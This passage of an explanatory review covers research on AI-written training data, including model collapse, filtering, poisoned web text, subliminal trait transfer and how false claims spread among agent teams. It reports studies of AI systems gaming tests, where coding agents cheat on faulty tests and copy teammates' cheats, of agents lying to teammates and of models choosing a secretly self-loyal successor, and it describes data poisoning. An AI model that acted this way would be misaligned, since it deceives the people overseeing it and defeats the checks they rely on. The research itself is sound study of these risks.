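Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic result. They ask what happens to one model as its training set grows, if a fixed share of the set is synthetic. For a linear model with plenty of data, the error is approximately

error ≈ σ²d ÷ n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of measurements in each, and σ² is the amount of random noise. The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, because a fit to the mixture ends up a fraction p of the way from the right answer to the wrong one.

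The table uses invented values (σ²d = 100 and c² = 1) to show when this matters.

| Synthetic share | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 0.000101 |
| 10% | 0.0200 | 0.0101 | 0.010001 |

A 1% share of AI text makes almost no difference to the small dataset. With a million examples, the error is twice what it would be without the AI text, and with 100 million it is about a hundred times what it would be. As the data grows, the model stops improving much, though it doesn't get worse. That is still a serious loss for a developer who pays for more data to get a better model.

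This is consistent with the results for accumulated data, because the papers make different assumptions about the AI text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add random noise, which partly averages out across batches, and Amin and colleagues assume that AI text improves as the models do. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed error that is always in the same direction, such as a thousand pages that all give the same wrong dose.

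The word "synthetic" is also misleading, because Dohmatob and colleagues apply it to any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. A human-written page that gives the wrong dose therefore counts as synthetic, while an accurate AI translation of a hospital leaflet might not. The theorem is an argument against training on inaccurate data, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

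A partial discount reduces the persistent part of the error but doesn't remove it. If a developer gives the synthetic examples half weight, a 10% share counts as about 5%, and the persistent error falls from 0.01 to about 0.003. Dohmatob and colleagues show that, to remove it completely, the weight has to shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

Their evidence from language models is weaker than their theory. They trained models with 124 to 204 million parameters on simple stories mixed with another model's imitations. The imitations slowed the gains from more data, but they predicted, rather than observed, that the gains would eventually stop. They also found that larger models could suffer more than smaller ones. When all the training data was synthetic, the larger models did better on real stories with less than 10 billion tokens of training data, but worse with more than 30 billion.

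### Synthetic data first, real data afterwards

Changing the order of the training examples can avoid strong collapse. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) analyse stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that language model training is based on. They find the same lasting error of about p²c² when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, but when all the synthetic examples come first, this error disappears as the amount of real data grows.

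A model with a single weight shows why. The correct weight is 10, the synthetic data implies 11, and the model starts at 0. If half the examples are synthetic and the two kinds are mixed, the weight settles near 10.5, because real examples keep moving it towards 10 and synthetic ones towards 11. If the synthetic examples come first, the weight reaches 11 and then moves towards 10 as the model trains on real examples. If each real example closes 1% of the remaining gap, 300 of them shrink the gap from 1 to 0.05. Without the synthetic stage, the same 300 examples would shrink it from 10 to 0.5.

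So flawed synthetic data can help a developer who is short of real data, provided it gives the model a better starting point than it would have without it. If the synthetic data implied a weight of 25, the model would start training on real data further from the truth than if it had skipped the synthetic data. Li and Zou state this condition exactly, including the random error left over from the first stage.

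The method works only if the developer can separate the two kinds of data. That is easy for synthetic data the developer made and hard for unlabelled AI text from the web.

### When models learn from one another

Most of this research is about one model trained on its own output, but the web contains text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as points in a network and draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Sources that never change, such as human data or a model that no one retrains, are stable. Collapse here means that a model's error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

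In one example, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns both from human text and from one of the three. The three collapse because none of them learns from a stable source. The fourth collapses too, even if most of its training data is human text, because it takes on a fixed share of the other model's error, which grows without limit.

A model trained entirely on AI text can avoid collapse if the models that wrote the text learn from stable sources. In one example, four models train on text from a fifth that never changes, and none of them collapses. If the fifth model starts training on text from one of the other four, all five collapse, even though one of those four also trains on human data.

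These results support tracing a text's sources rather than discounting it because an AI wrote it. But they assume that each round's data replaces the previous round's, that each arrow in the network always supplies at least a minimum share of the data, and that the amount of data per round doesn't grow too quickly. Keeping old data would amount to adding stable sources to the network.

### What checking changes

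A model can often produce a better answer than the one it would choose. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. Someone who could recognise the accurate candidates could therefore build a training set with accurate answers to about three times as many problems as the model usually answers accurately.

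The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, where a share p of the synthetic answers is wrong. The checker keeps some percentage of the right answers and a smaller percentage of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if

(1 − p) × share of right answers kept > p × share of wrong answers kept

For training to work, the odds that an answer is right, multiplied by the checker's likelihood ratio, must exceed 1. The pharmacist who checked a leaflet's warnings in an earlier example has a ratio of 3. If a checker with that ratio filters the answers, training works as long as fewer than 75% of them are wrong before filtering, compared with 50% if no one checks. In the theory, which assumes unlimited data, a model trained below this threshold becomes perfectly accurate, and one trained above it learns the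 opposite of the truth. In real training, the results wouldn't change so abruptly.

A more capable model isn't always a better checker. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama 2, they got worse results with Llama 3 as the checker than with Llama 2 itself.

Repeated checking has a different weakness. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for a linear model that repeated rounds of generating, checking and retraining pull the model towards what the checker treats as correct, even if the checker is wrong. In a simple example, the true value is 10, the checker is centred on 10.3 and the model starts at 9. If each round closes half the gap to the checker, the model moves to 9.65, 9.98, 10.14 and 10.22. Its error falls from 1 to 0.02 in two rounds and then climbs towards 0.3, so stopping after two rounds would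 give a better model than continuing.

Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in practice when they trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% that a checker rated most realistic. The final images were nearly as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real digits, while retraining without a checker ruined them. But the best checker was trained on those 60,000 digits, so the improvement came indirectly from real data. Weaker checkers led to smaller gains or to decline.

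Checking can remove wrong answers but can't supply missing ones. Yi and colleagues found that their checker rejected unusual digits too often, which reduced variety. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found a similar imbalance in school maths problems. After training on accumulated synthetic data, a Llama 3 model improved at problems about money, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra. The researchers therefore generated new questions about the skills each model was weakest at. One small model's average score on four tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9% with these questions, and to 71.5% with ordinary self-generated ones. A stronger model had checked the answers in both cases, so the extra gain came from the choice of questions.

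### Which assumptions match current training

Full replacement is the assumption furthest from current practice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first three generations of Llama on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, presumably adding new web text to old. Archives such as Common Crawl also preserve human text from the web before 2022. Developers could therefore recreate the conditions behind the best-known collapse results, but they have little reason to.

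Amin and colleagues' model is more realistic because new human text keeps arriving along with AI text. The estimated AI share is below the threshold of one half for web pages (24%) and new websites (35%), but close to it for new articles. The threshold comes from estimating an average, and nobody has shown that language models have the same one.

Developers also rarely train on synthetic data without filtering it, as Yi and colleagues note. Outside mathematics and code, a person or another model usually checks the data, so the trained model is more likely to gradually adopt the checker's mistakes than to collapse from unchecked data.

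The effect also depends on the number of generations. Many of the theorems describe what happens after unlimited generations, while developers have trained only a handful on a web with much AI text in it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily make a large model worse.

The assumptions behind strong collapse are the hardest to dismiss. It needs only one generation and a very large dataset, and adding new data to old doesn't prevent it, because archives preserve the mistakes in AI pages along with the human text. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so these errors may not average out. How much they limit current models depends on how inaccurate the AI text is after filtering, and a developer can't learn that in advance from any of these theories.

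## Whether to filter AI text out of training data

A developer who suspects that a model wrote a page in a web crawl can keep the page, remove it, down-weight it or tag it. Removing the page discounts it completely. Down-weighting discounts it partly by showing it less often during training, for example half as often as a page written by a person. Tagging adds a note at the top that a model wrote the page, in the hope that the new model learns from the page without copying its habits. The size of the discount then depends on how the new model learns to use the tag, and nobody seems to have published a large test of tagging on AI text from the web.

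Most of the evidence is about synthetic data that developers make on purpose. They know which model wrote it, from which sources and with what instructions, and they can throw away a bad batch. They usually know none of this about a page from a web crawl.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers had a small model, Mistral 7B, rephrase pages from Common Crawl, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They also had it write new textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl. They trained models on web text, synthetic text or a mixture, and measured each model's loss on text it hadn't seen. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

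With plenty of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a tenth to a fifth as many tokens. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbook chapters alone did notably worse than web text, though a mixture with one-third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

Rephrased pages keep the information their original authors provided, much as a translation keeps the information in a hospital leaflet. The model wrote the textbook chapters from only a topic, so their content came from its memory. This difference suggests that the source of a text's information matters more than whether a model chose the words.

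The web text in this study was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from replacing messy pages with clean prose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a harder comparison, a heavily filtered web collection called DCLM. Models with 1.2 billion parameters were each trained on 21 billion tokens, and their scores were averaged over 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Training on DCLM gave an average score of 13.77. The table shows the scores for web pages that a small model had rewritten in four formats.

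| Rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web text helped every format. Rewriting alone was not enough, since pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored only 13.14 even when mixed with web text.

A bigger model didn't write better training data. Training on maths problems written by a 1-billion-parameter model led to a score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for problems written by a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family. Variety seems to matter more. In a sample of maths problems, Qwen 3 always gave a full solution, while SmolLM2 did so only 68% of the time, yet training on SmolLM2's text produced better models. Of 1,000 Qwen outputs, 115 began with the same words, and SmolLM2's most common opening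 appeared only three times.

Rewriting also made low-quality web pages more useful for training. Models trained only on high-quality pages scored 11.82, and replacing half of those pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score to 12.99. Models trained on the low-quality pages in their original form scored 8.83.

The best share of synthetic text was about 30% for rephrased text in the first study and between 60% and 80% in the second. The studies used different formats and measures, and models trained on text laid out as questions may do better on tests made up of questions. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on two tests of common sense. Neither study shows whether the trained models learned more false claims. But both are evidence against removing all AI text on principle, because a developer who did so would lose some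 of the most useful training data available.

### AI text found in the wild

A direct test of filtering would compare a model trained on a recent web crawl with one trained on the same crawl without its AI text. It would also need a third model, trained on the crawl with the same number of pages removed at random, to separate the effect of removing AI text from the effect of having less data. No test like this seems to exist at a scale that would settle the question.

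The nearest thing to it is a 2024 analysis in *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's paper on an open training dataset. It covers 192 models, two trained on each of 96 web crawls. Models trained on the latest crawls did well, even though phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", had become much more common in those crawls. Hugging Face concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

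This is weak evidence, because crawls differ in many ways besides their AI text. Some older crawls did far worse than others, and Hugging Face couldn't find out why. The web also contained less AI text then. Visokay and colleagues' estimated growth rates imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, less than half the figure for August 2026.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, ran a much smaller test. Their tool scores a whole collection of documents for signs of AI text, such as a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and then removes the most suspicious batches. When they fine-tuned a model on contaminated data, the AI text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether removing it would help. Removing more text than was contaminated risked making the model worse.

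It is not even certain that developers with enough computing power should filter for quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample for many passes. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words had been shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together.

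Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving a crawl of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered could become the better choice once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By their formula for training compute, that is about 700 times what a trillion-parameter model would need for one pass over the crawl. Cleaning still helps in smaller training runs. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual hand-written rules with a small language model that extracts and cleans each page's text. This raised benchmark scores by 3.8% to 4.7% relative to the best alternative, for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

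Mohri and colleagues used only pages from before 2023, so their result is weak evidence about AI text. They also name an exception that could apply to AI text: false text that looks just like high-quality text could do harm, though they found little of it in their crawl. A model can learn to treat scrambled pages as a separate kind of text, but it has no such clue when a fluent page gives the wrong dose of ibuprofen.

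### What quality filters miss

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on text of this kind. Some website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages send the companies' crawlers to a service called Poison Fountain, which returns text and code with deliberate mistakes. One item is an ordinary-sounding report on a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The researchers checked 322 items by hand and found errors in 68%.

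They then ran the service's output through copies of the filters behind three well-known training datasets. The table shows how much text passed.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages in all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filters removed almost all of the corrupted text, but they also removed almost everything else. FineWeb's filters kept a far larger share of the corrupted text than of the real documentation it imitates. Most of the corrupted text that was removed had broken a rule that most words must contain a letter, which is unrelated to the text's mistakes.

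The filters were even less effective against corrupted code. About 94% of it passed the filters for a code dataset, compared with 95% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code samples the researchers had checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

Small changes in format could matter more than content. The researchers also generated pages of nonsense like those some sites use to trap crawlers. FineWeb's filters passed 92% of these pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop and 16% when it didn't.

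The six language models that Zhang and colleagues tried were unreliable at finding the mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human checkers themselves.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on such pages, so their findings don't show how much harm the pages do. They found only 564 different documents from publicly disclosed traps and poisoning services in Common Crawl's captures for the first half of 2026, and one such page in the parts of FineWeb they searched. A small number can still matter if an attacker designs the pages well. Earlier work they cite found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

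It is also unclear whether a language model writes Poison Fountain's text, so a filter for AI authorship might not catch it. Even if the filter did, it would treat a corrupted manual the same way as an accurate one written by the same model. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking facts and code, and using what is known about a page's source. Those checks would also catch mistakes made by people.

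### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even accurate AI text could change a model in ways its developer doesn't want. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with it. A typical experiment works like this:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else.
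3. They fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now says "cat" more often.

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, attribute it to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Training the student to produce numbers like the teacher's moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can also give it the teacher's love of cats. Students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). If traits passed easily between any two models in this way, that would be a strong reason to remove AI text, because nobody could find the traits by reading it.

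*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on a fine-tuning method called LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, a student named wolves as its favourite animal 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the prompt. Without the standard opening instructions it had seen in training, the rank-32 student named wolves only 13% of the time, compared with 9% before any fine-tuning.

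This would be reassuring about web text, since developers normally train all of a new model's weights on it. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found a much weaker effect between different models. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, and the median rise in those cases.

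| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So LoRA isn't necessary for the effect, at least in a very small model. Nief and colleagues mostly used chat models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, where training all the weights may work differently. Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after the students had trained so long that they got worse at predicting ordinary text.

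Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the trait. They drew new numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each one. In Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. A filter that inspects one page at a time would be unlikely to notice this signal, because each list looks random.

Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A developer can use those probabilities when training one model on another, but a web page contains only the words. Number lists are also an artificial test. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose.

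In these experiments, all of the student's training data came from one teacher with one strong trait. A web crawl mixes text from many models with text from people, which probably weakens any single trait. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer deliberately trains a model on the output of a closely related model, but then the developer knows which model produced the text and can test it for unwanted traits before training.

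### Text about AI is not text by AI

Developers might want to filter out text about AI or text written by AI, for different reasons. Some text fits only one of these categories. For example, a person may have written a novel about a murderous computer, and a model may have written a page about ibuprofen that never mentions AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the effect of training on text about AI. They suspected that a model trained on many stories of AI systems deceiving people would learn to predict that an AI assistant behaves that way, and then do so itself. To test this, they trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web data. For another, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI, which was about 9% of the data. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of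 the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

Each model then answered questions that offered a good and a bad option, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option.

| Training data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
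|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of good conduct helped much more, including in situations that the examples didn't cover. The advantage remained after later training in helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

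After the later training, however, the model that had read extra examples of bad conduct did better than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad conduct early may make it easier to train away. The questions measure which option a model picks in a short written scenario, and a model might act differently when carrying out a real task.

Language models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote all of the added documents. A developer who filtered out all AI-written text would have removed the examples that helped most and kept human-written novels about computers that kill people.

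### Why a watermark mostly finds a developer's own text

A company that watermarks its models' output has the secret key, so it can run its own detector on every page of a crawl before training. It can also set a very strict threshold. Suppose the company's marked text makes up 2% of a million pages. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other pages, the company will remove up to 20,000 marked pages and 9,800 unmarked ones. If it wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000, the company will remove about 10 unmarked pages. In the simplified 200-word example from earlier, the stricter threshold would still catch more than 99% of marked texts, though it would miss more marked text on real pages.

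A company can detect its own watermark more easily than a rival's, because the rival has good reason to keep its key secret and may not let a competitor run billions of pages through its detection service. So if every company filtered by watermark, each would remove mainly its own text and still train on everyone else's.

A company may still have good reason to filter out text written by its own models. Models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes, so a page by an older model is likely to repeat errors that the new one is already prone to. Subliminal learning is also strongest between closely related models, although a new model trained from different starting weights would be less susceptible. But the filter would also remove useful pages, such as accurate translations by older models.

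### Who would lose from a filter

Based on estimates by Visokay and colleagues, even a perfect filter on AI text would remove more than twice as large a share of pages from the least central websites as from the most central. The less central sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. Many of their owners may have used a chatbot to write up knowledge that can't be found on any other site.

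Filtering could also remove local news. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers that detected AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets. If only one local paper reports on a council meeting, filtering out its article leaves no record of the meeting in the training data. Repeated training on AI text also tends to destroy rare information like this, so a filter meant to prevent model collapse could cause some of the same loss.

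Detectors' mistakes add to the imbalance. Filtering with the open Pangram model would remove a large part of the bilingual web, because the model wrongly flags so many bilingual pages. Legal, medical and computing texts are at risk too, because people write them in repetitive ways that can resemble AI text. With a simple threshold, Myakala and colleagues' tool raised about four times as many false alarms as intended. Setting the threshold on separate samples of clean text and applying a statistical correction brought the rate close to the target.

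Even a good detector can remove a lot of human writing. The one in the earlier example catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If people wrote half of the AI pages and used a model only to edit them, 57% of the pages the detector removed would be wholly or partly written by people.

A narrower rule would remove a page flagged as AI-written only if its claims already appear elsewhere in the crawl or fail a check against its sources. For example, it would remove yet another rewrite of a hospital leaflet but keep a roofing contractor's price list. This rule would cost more to run than a detector alone, and its effect on a trained model is unknown.

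## How much agents should trust one another's messages

When a lead agent splits a research question among five others, all five reports it gets back are AI text, often from copies of one model. A discount for AI authorship therefore can't help it choose between them. A strong discount would also defeat the purpose of having a team, because the lead agent would be redoing the others' work if it reread every source before relying on a report.

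Trusting other agents' messages fully is no safer. Soffer and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning followed mistaken AI majorities somewhat more often than mistaken human ones. Developers' guidance deals mainly with whose instructions an agent should follow, not whose answers it should believe. To decide how far to rely on a report, the lead agent needs to know what evidence the sender saw and whether anyone has checked it, but teams of agents can lose that information within a few messages.

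### How a claim loses its source

Suppose a team is investigating whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a certain blood-pressure drug. One study followed only people who took both for more than ten days and found more kidney problems among them.

1. A search agent misreads the study and reports that it found no added risk in people who took both drugs for less than ten days. The report links to the study, so anyone who opened it could see the mistake.
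2. A second agent condenses five such reports into a paragraph, which says that short-term use is safe. All five links are now at the end, and nothing shows which of them supports that sentence.
3. The team's software saves the paragraph in a shared memory without the links.
4. An agent drafting the advice finds the sentence in memory and relies on it. Another agent, asked to check the draft, searches the same memory, finds the same sentence and reports that earlier research confirms the advice.
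5. The final report tells the user that two separate analyses found short-term use to be safe.

No agent lied, and only the first misread anything. The sentence lost its connection to the study in step 2 and its list of possible sources in step 3. In step 4 the checking agent mistook the error for evidence that the claim was true. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of this pattern, in which agents store early errors as assumptions and later encounter them as apparent corroboration. If the team publishes its report, other agents can find the claim by searching. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates this route alongside messages and private memory.

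The checking agent could have found the error by opening the study in step 4, if it had known which study to open. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), agent systems often record the sources and tools they use, but few connect those records to individual claims, stored memories and messages between agents.

### How one error spreads through a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a team as a network, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads the first's messages. They track the probability that each agent has adopted a particular false claim, either by stating it or by relying on it. In each round of messages, this probability changes as follows:

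new probability = (1 − δ) × old probability + (1 − old probability) × chance of catching the error

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error. Each teammate who holds the error passes it on with probability β each round. If k teammates hold it, an agent's chance of picking it up that round is 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

The researchers fitted β and δ to real runs. In teams where every agent read every other agent's messages, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. One mistaken teammate would therefore convert an agent 37% of the time, and three would do so 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). If all three got the claim from one source, the agent may be counting that source three times. Part of the rise could also be because agents are more likely to use a claim they see more often.

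The model also suggests why a mild discount wouldn't contain an error. In a team where everyone reads everyone, an error grows at first if β times the number of teammates each agent reads is greater than δ. With three teammates, that product is 1.11, and δ is 0.025. A discount that halved β would lower the product to about 0.56, so the error would still grow, but more slowly. The discount would presumably slow true claims too.

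Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work along a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph connect workers through a supervisor, and AutoGen and CAMEL let agents read one another's messages freely. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in some teams with a reviewer.

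An error that started with a supervisor spread to all the agents, while one that started with a worker spread to 16% of them in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. Correcting an error at the second step left one round of contaminated work to deal with, while waiting until the sixth left almost four.

These figures show how an error spreads after an agent accepts it, but they don't measure how easily agents accept errors. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final output. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final output in at least 85% of runs in every framework except CrewAI. The agents didn't believe everything they read, but they were poor at questioning claims that appeared to have official backing.

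### Tracking claims instead of messages

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that screens messages between the agents and records where each claim came from and which others support or contradict it. The program splits every message into single claims. It passes on those that follow from confirmed claims, and returns those that contradict confirmed claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence.

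Most of the processing goes to claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted. In Speed mode, the program tags them as uncertain and passes them on. Balanced mode checks them only if they come from influential agents, such as supervisors and summarisers, and Strict mode checks them all. The table compares these modes with three simpler defences, with results averaged over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim.

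| Defence | Final output free of the error | Output usable and free of the error | Tokens per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| Guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Guard that judges handovers between agents | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

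The last two defences kept the error out of most outputs, but usually left the team with nothing usable. If a message contains nine sound claims and one false one, a guard that can only accept or reject whole messages must either discard the sound claims or let the false one through. Detection alone achieved little, since with blocking switched off in Strict mode, only 3% of runs escaped the error, about the same as with no defence.

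Results were weaker than average for LangGraph, where all three modes stopped only 77% of errors disguised as urgent security warnings. The program checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A team working on an open research question has no such collection of settled facts, so it would have to leave more claims uncertain or do more searching.

### When one witness lies

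Agents can do well at combining what each of them knows. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents exchanged testimony and then held three rounds of discussion. Each team used copies of a single model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

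In one version, all five agents were honest. In the other, one of the two agents who had seen the last move lied about it. The researchers counted only the other four agents' votes. Before any testimony, over three-quarters of these votes were "unknown" and no team had a majority for the right place. After discussion, 72.5% of the honest teams had a correct majority, compared with 14.2% of the teams with a liar. When teams with a liar failed, about half settled on the place the liar had named and half reached no agreement.

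About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceived teams appeared as soon as the agents read one another's testimony. Discussion then helped the honest teams and moved the deceived teams further towards the false answer.

The second witness to the last move always told the truth, and the other three agents cited both witnesses about equally often. But the share of those three agents' statements that accepted the liar's location reached 70.7%, compared with 25.4% for the honest witness's. Believing the liar was sometimes reasonable. In a third of the stories, the liar invented a later move that a witness who had already left couldn't rule out, so the liar seemed to have the latest information. These invented moves did more harm than the other two kinds of lie.

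In a further test using only GPT-5.5, the researchers had the key witness leave before the discussion. When it left without testifying, the other four agents still found the truth in 93 of 120 runs. When it lied before leaving, they found it in only 37. By the last round of these runs, 273 honest agents were still citing the false testimony and 197 accepted the location it gave. So a team that removes an unreliable agent also has to withdraw the claims it left behind, which is only possible if the team knows which claims those are.

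Adding three sceptical observers with no evidence of their own to the discussion cut majorities for the false location by 90%, but it also reduced majorities for the true one. The observers seldom accepted either witness's account. They replaced errors with uncertainty, which is an improvement only when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

### When a teammate is honestly mistaken

Agents probably misread a page more often than they lie. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of three honest agents, some of which had read a false passage relevant to the question. It compared a debate among the agents with a majority vote among three answers that the same model gave separately, with the same number of false passages.

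When one of the three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate improved accuracy by up to 24 points. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

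The misinformed agents disagreed more often than other agents, but were no more persuasive when they did. The speaking order also gave some of them an advantage. Teammates adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of disagreements when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. A team can freely change that order, which is unrelated to the agents' reliability.

### Copying what a teammate did

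An agent can pick up bad conduct from a teammate without believing anything false. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

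Of these agents, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread without the "accepted" label. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The label "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. No person had approved it, yet agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. When Vaid added a note that an audit had since overturned the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that gets past the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated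 anyway.

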